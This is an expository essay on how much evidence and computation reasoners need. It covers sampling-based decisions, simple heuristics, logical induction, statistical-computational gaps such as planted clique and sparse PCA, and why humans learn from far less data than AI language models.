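*Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* applies this approach to a familiar bias. People remember a car crash much better than a routine drive home, and they give such extreme events too much weight. But a person with time to imagine only a few outcomes may be wise to include the disastrous ones.

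### Deciding from a single guess

Vul and colleagues calculated how much a mind loses by stopping early. Suppose a driver has to choose between a bridge and a tunnel, and given everything she knows about traffic, the bridge has a 70% chance of being faster. An ideal reasoner would work out this probability, always take the bridge and be right 70% of the time. The driver instead imagines one possible traffic pattern, with likelier patterns coming to mind more often, and takes the route that would be faster in that case.

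If she imagines one case and follows it, she chooses the bridge 70% of the time, with a 70% chance of being right, and the tunnel 30% of the time, with a 30% chance of being right. Altogether she is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If she imagines three cases and goes with the majority, she chooses the bridge 78.4% of the time and is right about 61% of the time.

| Cases imagined | Chance of being right |
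|---|---|
| None (a coin toss) | 50% |
| One | 58% |
| Three | 61% |
| Unlimited | 70% |

The first imagined case raises the chance of a right answer by eight percentage points, while the next two together raise it by a little over three. If a right answer is worth $1 and each case takes 3 cents' worth of effort, the first case is worth imagining because it adds 8 cents of expected value. The next two are not, because they add a little over 3 cents for 6 cents' worth of effort.

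The only drawback of thinking may be the time it takes. Suppose a worker makes choices like this all day, each taking ten seconds to carry out, and imagining a case takes one second. Guessing at random gives 180 right answers an hour. Imagining one case slows the worker down slightly but gives about 190. Imagining three gives only about 170. Even if five seconds of thought could achieve the full 70%, the worker would get just 168. When choices take longer to carry out, each second of thought adds proportionally less to the total time, so more thinking is worthwhile. If each choice took 100 seconds to carry out, the best policy would be to imagine seven cases.

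This example understates how well quick decisions do in general, because it uses a probability of around 0.7, where extra thought helps most. At 0.5 nobody can do better than guess, and near 1 the first imagined case almost always gives the right answer. When Vul and colleagues averaged over all the probabilities and set the loss from an error equal to the gain from a success, imagining a single case was still the best policy whenever acting took less than ten times as long as imagining a case.

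People seem to decide in roughly this way. When people are asked how long a cake will bake if it has already been in the oven for 45 minutes, their median answer is close to the ideal Bayesian prediction, but the individual answers are spread out as if each person had thought of only one or a few cakes. Across 25 earlier studies of repeated choices, Vul and colleagues found that people behaved as if they took more samples when more money was at stake, with a correlation of 0.61.

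The policy can be dangerous when the stakes are high. Someone who decides whether to play Russian roulette by imagining a single outcome will fail to imagine the bullet five times out of six. Vul and colleagues suggest that a mind could reduce this risk by imagining high-stakes outcomes more often than their probability warrants, which fits the account of why people overweight extreme events.

### Whether such models can explain anything

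A theory that lets researchers choose how much effort thinking takes could fit almost any behaviour. If people imagine one case, the researcher can assume that imagining takes a lot of effort, and if they imagine ten, that it takes little. Older rational models already let a researcher adjust the prior, the data and the person's goals. Resource-rational models also let the researcher adjust which operations the mind can perform and how much effort each one takes.

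In commentaries published with Lieder and Griffiths's article, Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford objected that researchers had no principled way of choosing the limits in their models, so the models differed widely. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus accused Lieder and Griffiths of selecting studies that made biases look rational. Lieder and Griffiths replied that researchers have to ground any proposed limit in evidence or test it. They denied selecting favourable studies, but accepted that researchers might leave failed analyses unpublished. They also said they were offering a way to study the mind, not claiming that people are rational.

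This answer works in principle but less well in practice. Vul and colleagues admit that they are speculating when they estimate that a mental sample takes roughly a tenth of the time it takes to act. Their finding about stakes is more persuasive because it follows from the theory without an exact figure for that time.

The models can also fail. When people had to judge whether more dots on a screen were moving left or right, they gathered more evidence than the resource-rational amount, which would have earned them the most per second. This was unexpected because psychologists have often accused people of deciding too quickly. A modeller could reconcile the theory with this result by supposing that people dislike mistakes more than the experimenters assumed, but that would be legitimate only if a separate experiment measured the dislike.

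### When ignoring information improves predictions

In all these accounts, a mind gives up some accuracy to save effort. Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that a mind can often save effort without losing accuracy. They say it could make better predictions by ignoring some of what it knows, even if gathering information and thinking took no effort.

Their best-known example is a rule called take-the-best. Someone using it to judge which of two cities has more people first ranks clues, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league, by how often each has pointed to the right answer. They then go down the list to the first clue on which the cities differ, choose the city it favours, and ignore the rest. In 20 studies on subjects ranging from biology to economics, take-the-best used an average of 2.4 clues per decision. Multiple regression, a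 standard statistical method that gives every clue its own weight, used 7.7. Regression fitted known cases more closely, but take-the-best predicted new cases more accurately.

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain the result by splitting the average squared error of a method's predictions into parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that remains after averaging a method's answers over many different samples of data. Variance measures how much the method's answers change from one sample to another. Noise is the variation in the data that no method can predict. A rigid method tends to have high bias, and a flexible one tends to have high variance because it fits accidents in the sample as if they were patterns.

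Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves of increasing complexity to samples of 30 days from London's daily temperatures in 2000. More complex curves matched the sampled days more closely, but a fairly simple curve, with only five adjustable numbers, best predicted the other days. Curves more complex than that predicted less well because they bent to follow individual warm and cold days that had nothing to do with the season.

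An ideal reasoner with a good prior wouldn't have to ignore any evidence, because it could give unreliable evidence less weight. Suppose the temperature in a village differs from the regional average by an amount whose square averages 1, and the only thermometer there has an average squared error of 4. Ignoring the thermometer and reporting the regional average gives an average squared error of only 1, which is better than taking the reading at face value. But the best policy is to give the thermometer a fifth of the weight and the regional average four-fifths. The average squared error is then 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8, which is lower than using either alone.

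This reply saves Good's theorem but depends heavily on the prior. If the reasoner wrongly believed that villages differed from the average by about ten degrees, it would give the thermometer 96% of the weight and have an error of about 3.7, much worse than if it had ignored the thermometer. Good's theorem guarantees only that looking at the evidence is best by the reasoner's own estimate, which can be wrong if its prior is bad. Solomonoff induction has a prior meant for every computable world, but no physical mind can use it exactly.

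Gigerenzer and Brighton largely accept that success depends on such assumptions. They describe every method of learning as a bet on which patterns will occur. Take-the-best works when it is safe to ignore how the clues depend on one another. In one artificial environment, they found that it did worse than a version of the rule that accounted for these dependencies. Regression also isn't an ideal reasoner, so outperforming it doesn't show that ignoring information is better than making the best possible use of that information.

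Their results show that saving evidence and saving computation needn't conflict. A mind that makes the right assumptions about the world can reach a good answer from two or three clues with hardly any arithmetic. Such assumptions therefore support both the evidence claim and the hardware claim, for as long as they fit the world.

### Beliefs that improve through thought alone

Bayesian theory doesn't measure the value of thinking, because a perfect Bayesian has already done all of it. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues illustrate it in *Logical Induction* (2016) with the 87,653rd digit of π. Suppose the digit is 7. That is then a logical truth, so any true statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. Under the laws of probability, a conclusion is at least as probable as any statement that implies it. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure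 of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated anything.

Real reasoners can reduce some of their uncertainty just by thinking. You have to look at a coin to learn how it landed, but you can calculate a digit of π without any new evidence. Garrabrant and colleagues call the first kind of uncertainty empirical and the second logical, and most practical problems involve both.

The paper "Logical Induction" proposes a method in which a reasoner's probabilities are prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. A slow but reliable process keeps proving theorems and settling bets. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can run efficiently could make unlimited profits from the reasoner's prices while risking only a limited amount.

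Suppose the market keeps pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for one distant digit after another. A trader could sell a share in each statement and pay out a dollar only about one time in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents a share. A logical inductor's prices can't allow such profits forever, so they have to settle near 10 cents, even for digits it hasn't yet had time to calculate. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor also learns many other such patterns well before it can prove the individual statements. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) adds that, given enough time to think, a logical inductor can learn from observations about as generally as any method could.

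Thinking of this kind can extract new evidence from old records. Suppose an observatory's log gives a comet's position, and a new theory's prediction of that position takes a year to calculate. Until someone finishes the calculation, astronomers can't use the log to test the theory. If the prediction then matches the log, and the rival theory gave that position only one chance in a thousand, the log provides about ten bits of evidence for the new theory without any new observations.

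Logical induction shows that a computable reasoner can improve its beliefs by thought in a principled way, but not that it can do so with little computation. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently, and its guarantees may take an extremely long time to apply. It also has no way of deciding what is worth thinking about, which is the problem Good and Simon wanted to solve.

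### What cheaper thinking would change

A mind that could think faster than people should waste less of its evidence. Suppose the worker who makes a choice every ten seconds could imagine a case in a hundredth of a second instead of a full second. The worker should then imagine about 25 cases for each choice instead of one, which would take a quarter of a second and lead to the right choice 69% of the time instead of 58%. Both versions of the worker have the same evidence, and both use it sensibly given how long they take to imagine a case.

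More speed could not take the worker past 70%. Only new information about the choices could do that, so the return on faster thinking diminishes quickly. How much a more capable mind could gain from speed depends on how much of the available information people leave unused, which will vary by task.

The claim that a more capable mind could need less evidence doesn't depend on whether people ignore evidence for good reason or by mistake. If they ignore it because thinking takes them too much effort, a mind that thinks with less effort could use it. If they ignore it by mistake, a mind that reasons better could use it even if thinking took just as much effort. The explanation matters more for the claim about hardware, because a mind can correct a mistake without extra hardware but can't always do more thinking without it.

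Shrinking a mind's hardware can make it use evidence less efficiently. If the worker's brain were ten times slower, so that imagining one case took ten seconds, the best policy would be to ignore the evidence and guess at random. A small machine could avoid this only with an algorithm that reached equally good judgements in fewer operations. A designer who wants a mind that needs little evidence and little hardware has to find such algorithms, or build in assumptions about the world that are likely to hold, like the one behind take-the-best.

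Snap decisions are also a poor guide to how much evidence scientists waste. A choice between a bridge and a tunnel may deserve a second's thought, but a physicist and hundreds of colleagues may spend years thinking about one expensive measurement. People think harder when more is at stake, so they have probably left less evidence unused in the records they care about most. Even so, physicists have been limited by what human brains can calculate and by the theories anyone has thought of.

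## When computation can make up for missing data

For some simplified problems, mathematicians can calculate how much a better thinker could learn from a fixed set of data and how much computation that would take. No reasoner can succeed with less than a certain amount of data. With more than that, a reasoner with unlimited time succeeds, but the known fast methods often need much more data.

### A limit that applies to every reasoner

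No design could find the contaminated sample among 1,024 with fewer than ten dishes. The same counting argument limits how often a reasoner with too little data can be right, whatever the question. Suppose a question has 1,024 equally likely answers and the reasoner has only eight yes-or-no results. Those results can come out in 256 ways. The reasoner settles on one answer for each, so it can name at most 256 of the 1,024 answers and will be right at most a quarter of the time.

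Real data are noisy, and a result may provide only a fraction of a bit. An inequality named after the information theorist Robert Fano covers this case:

chance of error ≥ 1 − (bits of information in the data + 1) ÷ log₂(number of equally likely answers)

"Information" here means information about the question, averaged over the possible data. With 1,024 answers and four bits, the chance of error is at least 1 − 5/10, or 50%. The reasoner can do that well only because four bits is an average. For example, the data might reveal the whole answer 40% of the time and nothing otherwise.

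The formula doesn't include the reasoner's intelligence, speed or memory. A reasoner can use less data only if it accepts a rougher answer or has good reason, before it starts, to think some answers are more likely than others.

### Finding 100 genes among 10,000

Suppose a hospital measures the activity of 10,000 genes in each patient, and a hidden process makes 100 of them vary together. Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the weighted combination of measurements that varies most from patient to patient. Sparse PCA also assumes that only a few of the measurements matter. Researchers have used it in genomics, brain imaging and text analysis, according to *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026).

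With unlimited computation, the number of patients needed grows roughly as the number of genes that matter times the logarithm of the number measured. *Combinatorial Sparse PCA Beyond the Spiked Identity Model* (2026) gives this rule, which here means 100 × ln(10,000), or about 920 patients. In this field, a method is "fast" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. Known fast methods need on the order of 100², or 10,000 patients, and some need an extra logarithmic factor. A method that ignores sparsity also needs about 10,000 patients, because it needs about as many patients as there are genes.

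The square arises because the pattern is spread thinly across 100 genes. Suppose the hidden process doubles the variance of the right weighted combination of those genes. The correlation between any two of them is then only about 0.01 in size. Among N patients, two unrelated genes will show a correlation of about 1/√N by chance. With 920 patients this is 0.033, about three times the real correlations, and it falls to 0.01 only with 10,000 patients. A method that compares genes in pairs therefore needs about 10,000 patients.

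A method that tests whole sets of 100 genes can work with less data, because the variance doubles when it reaches the right set. But there are about 10²⁴² such sets, and at one operation per set, Byrnes's gaming card would take about 10²²⁰ years to test them all.

| Patients (very roughly) | What a reasoner can do |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 920 | Impossible: no reasoner can reliably find the genes |
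| 920 to 10,000 | Possible but too slow: exhaustive search works, but no known fast method does |
| More than 10,000 | Easy: fast methods work |

These rough figures ignore constants and signal strength, which matter a good deal in practice. Picking one set out of 10²⁴² takes about 803 bits, and a signal of the strength described above provides at most about 0.22 bits per patient. By Fano's inequality, even an unlimited mind would need about 3,600 patients, not 920. The rough figures are more useful for showing how the gap grows than for predicting how many patients are needed. If 1,000 variables out of a million mattered, the rough estimates would be about 13,800 patients for an unlimited reasoner and a million for a fast method.

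Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, calls the three regions "impossible", "hard" and "easy". Statisticians have proved that no method works in the impossible region, that exhaustive search works in the hard region and that fast methods work in the easy region. Nobody has proved that no fast method works in the hard region.

Researchers have made the fast methods much faster. One standard approach takes time that grows at least as the fourth power of the number of variables, while a newer one takes time that grows as the square. For 10,000 variables, the standard approach takes at least 10¹⁶ steps and the newer one takes 10⁸, ignoring constant factors. These gains reduce computation, but the boundary is still at about 10,000 patients.

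### A hidden group of friends

The belief that the middle region really is slow rests largely on a different puzzle, called the planted clique problem. It starts with a million people, any two of whom have a 50% chance of knowing each other. Someone secretly picks a group of them and introduces all its members to each other. The task is to find the group from a complete list of who knows whom. A larger group leaves stronger evidence, so its size plays the same role as the number of patients in the gene study.

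Among a million people, the largest group of mutual acquaintances that arises by chance has about 40 members, or 2 × log₂(1,000,000). A planted group smaller than that can't be told apart from the groups that arise by chance. Exhaustive search can find a planted group that is slightly larger, but there are about 10¹⁹² groups of 40 to check.

The simplest fast method is to count each person's acquaintances. Each person knows about 500,000 others, give or take 500. Joining a planted group of k people adds only about k/2 acquaintances, because a member would already know about half the group by chance. This increase matches the chance variation of 500 when k is about 1,000, the square root of a million. The group has to be several times larger than that for its members to stand out from the outsiders who happen to know the most people.

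Cleverer methods do better. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, give the best known tradeoff between running time and the size of the group. Their guarantees hold for very large n, the number of people, but applied to a million people they give these figures:

| Smallest group found | Running time grows roughly as |
|---|---|
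| 607 | n² |
| 332 | n^2.37 |
| 152 | n^3.25 |
| 76 | n^4.20 |

At the end of the table, halving the group's size multiplies the time by nearly n, which here is nearly a million. The time in the second row depends on how quickly computers can multiply matrices, so it has already improved. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a list of results on the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website, includes a method that lowers the exponent from 2.37 to 2.25. Fast methods can find a group whose size is any fixed fraction of √n, but they take longer as the fraction gets smaller. When the fraction shrinks toward zero as n grows, nobody has found a fast method despite decades of trying, and the planted clique conjecture is that none exists.

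In *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* (2013), Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet showed how to quickly turn a planted clique puzzle into a sparse PCA problem. A fast method that worked in the sparse PCA gap would therefore also find cliques thought to be out of reach of any fast method. Their result was about detecting whether a pattern exists. *Statistical and computational trade-offs in estimation of sparse principal components* (2014) extended it to finding the pattern, under a weaker assumption about cliques.

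The main evidence for the conjecture is that whole families of methods provably fail. One family is low-degree polynomials, which add up small local patterns in the data. For example, counting pairs of acquaintances is a polynomial of degree 1, and counting triangles of mutual acquaintances has degree 3. Wein reports that such methods fail for groups much smaller than √n, even when the degree can grow with the size of the problem. This is fairly strong evidence because these polynomials can imitate many of the best algorithms in the field. But it doesn't cover every algorithm, and in one well-known problem an algebraic trick succeeds although low-degree polynomials fail.

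### When using the least data costs the most

Suppose a machine has 1,000 switches, and some are live, but we don't know which. Each test picks switches at random and shows whether the number of live ones among them is odd or even. If the results are always right, slightly more than 1,000 tests are enough to find the live ones. Each result is an equation, and a laptop can solve the equations by elimination, the method taught in school, in about a billion steps. Low-degree polynomials can't do this, because every small group of switches looks random on its own.

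Suppose one report in ten is wrong, and nobody knows which. Researchers call this problem learning parity with noise, and *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) notes its similarity to learning with errors, a problem on which some modern encryption depends. Each report now provides at most 0.53 bits, so the information limit rises from 1,000 reports to about 1,900, but the computation required grows enormously. Elimination fails because adding equations together compounds their errors until the result is no better than a coin toss.

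One way around this is to pick 1,000 reports at random, solve them as if all were right, and check the solution against the remaining reports. With only 1,900 reports, of which about 190 are wrong, this takes around 10⁶⁷ attempts. With a million reports to pick from, it takes around 10⁴⁶, which is a factor of 10²¹ fewer but still far too many to carry out.

Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a better use for extra reports. If two reports involve exactly the same switches within some block of the machine, adding them cancels that block and leaves a smaller problem. The combined report is less reliable because it is wrong whenever exactly one of the two is wrong, which happens 18% of the time. The method also needs an enormous number of reports, because matching pairs are rare. Even with that many reports, its running time grows only slightly more slowly than exponentially. *Learning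 Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) still assumes that no fast method can solve noisy parity.

### Saving time with more data

Learners with plenty of examples can make the same exchange deliberately. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Eran Tromer showed in 2012 that for some learning problems, the running time can fall exponentially while the number of examples grows only as a fixed power. They assumed only that one-way permutations exist, which are scrambling procedures that are easy to run but hard to reverse. Berthet and Rigollet acknowledge in *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* that this assumption is much weaker than their own assumption about cliques.

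The 2012 example was built for the purpose, using ideas from cryptography. Shalev-Shwartz, Amit Daniely and Nati Linial then found a more natural one in *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors* (2013). The learner must find a rule that gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features present and answers yes or no according to the total. Each example has only three features present. With 1,000 features, on the order of 1,000 examples would be enough for a learner with unlimited time, but their fast method needs on the order of a million. If a standard conjecture about random logical formulas is true, no fast method can learn the rule from the smaller number.

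Reducing computation doesn't always require much more data. Michael Jordan and Venkat Chandrasekaran studied estimators that replace a complicated set of possible answers with a larger, simpler one that is easier to search. The simpler set lets in more noise, and extra data compensate for it. In the examples in *On statistics, computation and scalability* (2013), the methods that use less computation seem to match the more demanding ones without needing many more data points. Extra data also take time to read, and *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs via Convex Relaxation* (2012) points out that beyond some amount it is quicker to throw the surplus away.

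The trade also works in reverse, as when AI developers spend extra computation on a limited stock of text. Memory can be traded for data too, and mathematicians have proved theorems about this that don't rely on unproven conjectures. For the machine with perfectly reliable reports, Ran Raz proved in 2016 that a learner whose memory is smaller than a certain fraction of n² bits, where n is the number of switches, needs exponentially many reports. A learner that can store about n reports needs only about n of them. *A Unified Approach to Memory-Sample Tradeoffs for Detecting Planted Structures* (2026) proves a tradeoff between memory and data for a version of the clique problem with two separate sets of people. In these problems the evidence claim and the hardware claim conflict, because shrinking the mind's memory raises the number of observations it needs.

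### Reading less of the input with a quantum computer

A quantum computer sometimes needs exponentially fewer reads of its input than an ordinary computer, because it can spread a single read over many positions. Peter Shor's 1994 method for factoring large numbers works this way, but it depends on a repeating pattern in the input. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that the reduction can't be exponential for yes-or-no questions about random strings, which almost never contain such a pattern.

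The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the conjecture in November 2026, using an unreleased Anthropic model. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains that if a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question with T reads of a random string, an ordinary computer can closely predict the chance that the answer is yes, for nearly all such strings. The number of reads the ordinary computer needs grows at most as a fixed power of T.

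The theorem guarantees that as long as the quantum computer's chance of outputting yes still varies noticeably from string to string, at least one bit of the input is influential. Flipping that bit changes the chance by at least a certain amount on average. The ordinary computer reads that bit, looks for the next influential one, and stops when the bits it hasn't read hardly affect the chance of a yes.

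The theorem is narrower than some people thought. Aaronson (2026) points out in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that it doesn't affect Shor's method or the simulation of chemistry. It also doesn't rule out exponential savings on random strings when the task is to search for something instead of answering yes or no. Even a saving limited to a fixed power can be large, such as when a quantum computer needs ten reads and an ordinary computer needs a thousand. The result matters to the evidence claim mainly as an analogy, because reading a stored record isn't the same as observing the world. For example, a hospital can't examine its patients in superposition.

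### How much of this is proved

A proof that planted clique has no fast solution would settle P versus NP, the question of whether every puzzle whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. But a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't settle planted clique, because it would concern the hardest cases, and planted clique concerns typical random ones. For example, *Sparse PCA with Overlapping Supports* (2026) notes that sparse PCA is NP-hard. So unless P equals NP, every fast method fails on some data sets, but a hospital's data might not be among them.

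AI systems settled many famous problems in theoretical computer science in 2026, but apparently not planted clique, sparse PCA or noisy parity. Fortnow's list, which runs to 7 October, includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles, but no title about those three problems. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that theorists had considered this a "warmup" for P versus NP since the late 1970s. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026), from October, extends the gap between what is possible and what can be done quickly to new problems, but it still assumes a conjecture.

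The exponential-time hypothesis, a trusted conjecture about hardness introduced in 1999, turned out to be false. According to it, any method for solving a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT must take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI disproved it in October 2026 by finding a method whose running time grows slightly more slowly. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recalls that researchers had used the hypothesis to derive many other results, including limits on how quickly anyone could find cliques in an arbitrary network. The new method is still nowhere near fast, and it doesn't contradict the planted clique conjecture. But its discovery shows that decades of failure to find a better algorithm are weaker evidence that none exists than many theorists thought.

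### What a better mind could gain

In the gene study, a mind with unlimited computation could in principle find the pattern from several times fewer patients than today's fast methods need, and its advantage would grow with the size of the problem. But no mind could find the pattern from 50 patients if the signal were as weak as the one described above.

Extra speed alone would help little. In the time an ordinary machine takes to find a planted group of about 152 people, a machine a million times faster could find one of about 76. Solving noisy parity with the fewest possible reports would take 10⁶⁷ attempts, which the faster machine would finish in the time an ordinary machine takes to make 10⁶¹. To gain much more, a mind would need a method that nobody has thought of, and if the conjectures are true, no such method exists for these problems. When even an idealised version of a problem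 is too hard, Wein advises making the problem easier, for example by collecting more data.

Real problems may have more structure than the idealised ones, though. Suppose biologists had already sorted the 10,000 genes into 100 pathways of 100 genes each, and knew which genes in each pathway rise together and which move the opposite way. If the hidden process followed one of those pathways, there would be 100 candidates instead of 10²⁴², and finding the right one would take about seven bits of information instead of 803. A laptop could check them all in an instant, and about 100 patients would usually be enough. But discovering the pathways would have taken experiments too.

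## Why people learn from less data than AI models, and how far the gap can be closed

By the age of 20, people have heard and read a few hundred million words at most, and they can follow an argument, hold down a job and learn a new board game in an evening. The AI language models that can do comparable things have trained on trillions of words. Human learning is the best proof we have that it is possible to learn much more from the same amount of data than current AI does. It doesn't show that a more capable mind could reach the same conclusions as people with less evidence. But since people can learn from thousands of times less data than these models, there is little reason to assume that people are at the limit.

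### How large the gap is

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are text fragments of about four characters each. Patel calls the difference close to a millionfold, which is the top of his own range. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a LessWrong essay that takes the opposite side, lists recent open models that trained on about 15 to 40 trillion tokens, or 75,000 to 200,000 times Patel's figure for a person.

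The Stanford psychologist Michael Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, put the gap at three to five orders of magnitude. He allowed for how much children's surroundings differ:

| Learner | Language received |
|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million words |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million words |
| Twenty-year-old who hears a lot and reads two or three books a week | 400 million words |
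| GPT-3 (2020) | 500 billion tokens |
| Chinchilla (2022) | about 1 trillion tokens |

The two writers agree on how much data people learn from. Patel's estimate of the gap between people and models is larger mainly because the newest models have trained on at least ten times as much text as Chinchilla.

Neither ratio measures sample efficiency, because the learners don't end up at the same level. A leading model can answer questions about far more law, chemistry and programming than any one person can, and according to the LessWrong essay, language models were already better than people at predicting the next word of a text by 2022. Nobody knows how many words a person would need to hear to match them at that. The gap is still hard to dismiss, because people do so well with so little data. As Frank points out, even a child who has heard a tenth as much speech as others can learn the rules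 of a new game at school, while in 2023 a model trained on that much text produced little more than incoherent autocomplete.

### Training a model on a child's share of words

Since 2023, researchers have run a yearly competition called BabyLM to see what a model can learn from at most 100 million words, roughly the number a child hears by age 13. *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best models in the first round came within a few percentage points of people on tests of judging which sentences are grammatical. So learning the rules of English grammar, at least, doesn't require trillions of words. But judging sentences is much easier than reasoning about a new problem, and Wilcox and colleagues don't claim that the models learn the way children do.

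The competition has also tested ideas about why children are so efficient. One is that adults simplify their speech, so children in effect get easy language first and harder language later. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that ordering the text from simple to difficult didn't seem to help, except in a 2024 entry that varied the kind of word the model had to guess, beginning with nouns and verbs. The overall winner that year, GPT-BERT, was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in words missing from the middle of a sentence. It got more practice out of each sentence, which is a small example of replacing data with computation.

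The organisers have since limited how much total training a model can get. According to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), a model in the 100-million-word track of the 2026 round may be trained on no more than a billion words, counting repeats. That allows ten passes over the full text, still more repetition than a child gets.

### Evolution and the genome

Patel disputes the common explanation that people need less data because evolution already did their training for them. The genome is too small to pass on anything like a trained model, even if every letter described the brain. It has about three billion letters, and each is one of four, so it takes two bits. The whole genome would therefore fit in about 750 megabytes. A model with five trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about five terabytes at one byte each, or nearly 7,000 times as much.

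Natural selection could have handed down a good way of learning, which takes much less space. Patel thinks it found good settings for the learning process and good goals for it to pursue. Curiosity is the best example of such a goal. In Atari games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are rare, ordinary learning programs mostly fail because they seldom stumble on anything worth repeating. Agent57, a program that rewards itself for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual test set. But Byrnes doubts that such inborn rewards account for much of the gap, and thinks a learning algorithm that nobody has yet discovered explains more of it.

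Some evidence suggests that a small head start can help a model learn even if it contains no facts. Lee and colleagues (2026), whose experiment the LessWrong essay describes, first trained a model to predict patterns from cellular automata, which are grids that change according to fixed rules. After 160 million tokens of these patterns, the model learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. The patterns helped more than first training on ten times as much web text, apparently because they gave the model practice at working out a hidden rule and applying it. But a 1.6-fold gain is tiny compared with the 100,000-fold gap between people and models.

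If the rest of the gap comes from a learning algorithm that fits in the genome, that supports the claim that a more capable mind could reach the same conclusions with less evidence. A designer who found the same algorithm would not have to repeat the millions of lifetimes evolution took to find it.

### What the senses add

Children also learn from what they see and touch, most of which is left out of word counts. The LessWrong essay estimates that the eyes send the brain about 10 million bits a second, based on measurements of guinea-pig retinas. With a small allowance for having two eyes, this comes to about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by the age of 12. That is about 15 times the information in a 40-trillion-token text collection, so by this measure the child has received more data than a model trained on that collection.

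Patel and Byrnes both reply that people born blind, and people who are both deaf and blind, are as intelligent as anyone else, except at tasks that depend on a missing sense. Neither cites a study, but the general point is hard to deny. How much it proves depends on vision's share of the data reaching the brain, which Byrnes and the essayist estimate differently. Byrnes recalls that it is over 99%. If so, a blind child receives at most about 2.4 × 10¹³ bits, around a seventh of the text collection. The essayist guesses that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of one's own body together add about as much data as vision, in which case losing sight would only halve the total.

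I put little weight on either count, since most of these bits are repetition. A child who looks at the same kitchen wall for an hour receives 36 billion bits and learns almost nothing. Blind and sighted children may share a small amount of very useful experience, such as learning that objects persist when nobody is touching them and that pushing things moves them. A text-only model has to infer such facts from descriptions.

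Adding pictures hasn't yet helped small models much. The 2024 BabyLM competition included a track with images and captions, and The Transmitter reports that no team beat the organisers' baseline models. This is weak evidence, because captioned photographs are a poor substitute for a child's experience of moving around a room.

### What people know before they start

Comparing how much data people and AI models need to learn a single skill can be very unfair to the AI, because the person already knows what a road, an enemy or a wall is. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its driving software. A person can become competitive at the strategy game StarCraft II in under a year. The program AlphaStar studied about 18 years of recorded human games and then played itself for some 13,300 years, by the LessWrong essay's calculation.

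In 2018, Dubey and colleagues measured how much such knowledge matters by removing the cues that players rely on in a simple platform game. They turned recognisable objects into plain blocks, scattered distracting blocks, disguised which surfaces could bear weight, made similar things look different and turned the whole game on its side. Most of these changes slowed players considerably even when made alone. When the researchers hid the main cues about objects together, the time people took to finish rose from under two minutes to over 20, and their exploration became nearly random. A learning program that played a smaller version was largely unaffected by most of the changes, since it had never used those cues.

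People kept some advantages even in the hardest version, because they could still see, steer and expect objects to stay put. One commenter on the essay described the reverse experiment, in which researchers gave a program built-in concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals. The program then learned Atari-style games almost as quickly as people do. These results suggest that much of people's apparent advantage in learning comes from knowledge they already have.

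This explains why the teenager needs only 20 hours, but not the gap in lifetime experience. The knowledge that Dubey's players relied on came mostly from childhood, so it counts as data they had already used. Patel includes the teenager's earlier life and still finds a difference of three to four orders of magnitude. That estimate is roughly right, since sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours, and driving 10 billion miles at 30 miles an hour takes about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times as long. However, Tesla may not train on every mile, and its program has to fit in 16 gigabytes of memory in the car.

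Patel's second objection is that if prior knowledge were the whole explanation, a model that had already read the internet should pick up each new skill as easily as an educated adult does. Instead, AI companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill, even formatting a Word document. The essay answers that models often do learn quickly from material they are given during a session. A leading model can usually use an unfamiliar piece of software correctly after being shown its documentation once. Both are right, but about different kinds of learning. Changing a model's parameters takes a great many examples, while learning within a single session may take only one, but the model does not retain what it learned after the session ends.

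### The size of the brain

Larger models need less data to reach the same level of performance, and the human brain has about 150 trillion synapses, roughly 15 times the rumoured number of parameters in one of the largest current models. The LessWrong essay suggests that because a person can collect only so much data in a lifetime, natural selection favoured an enormous brain that could learn more from it.

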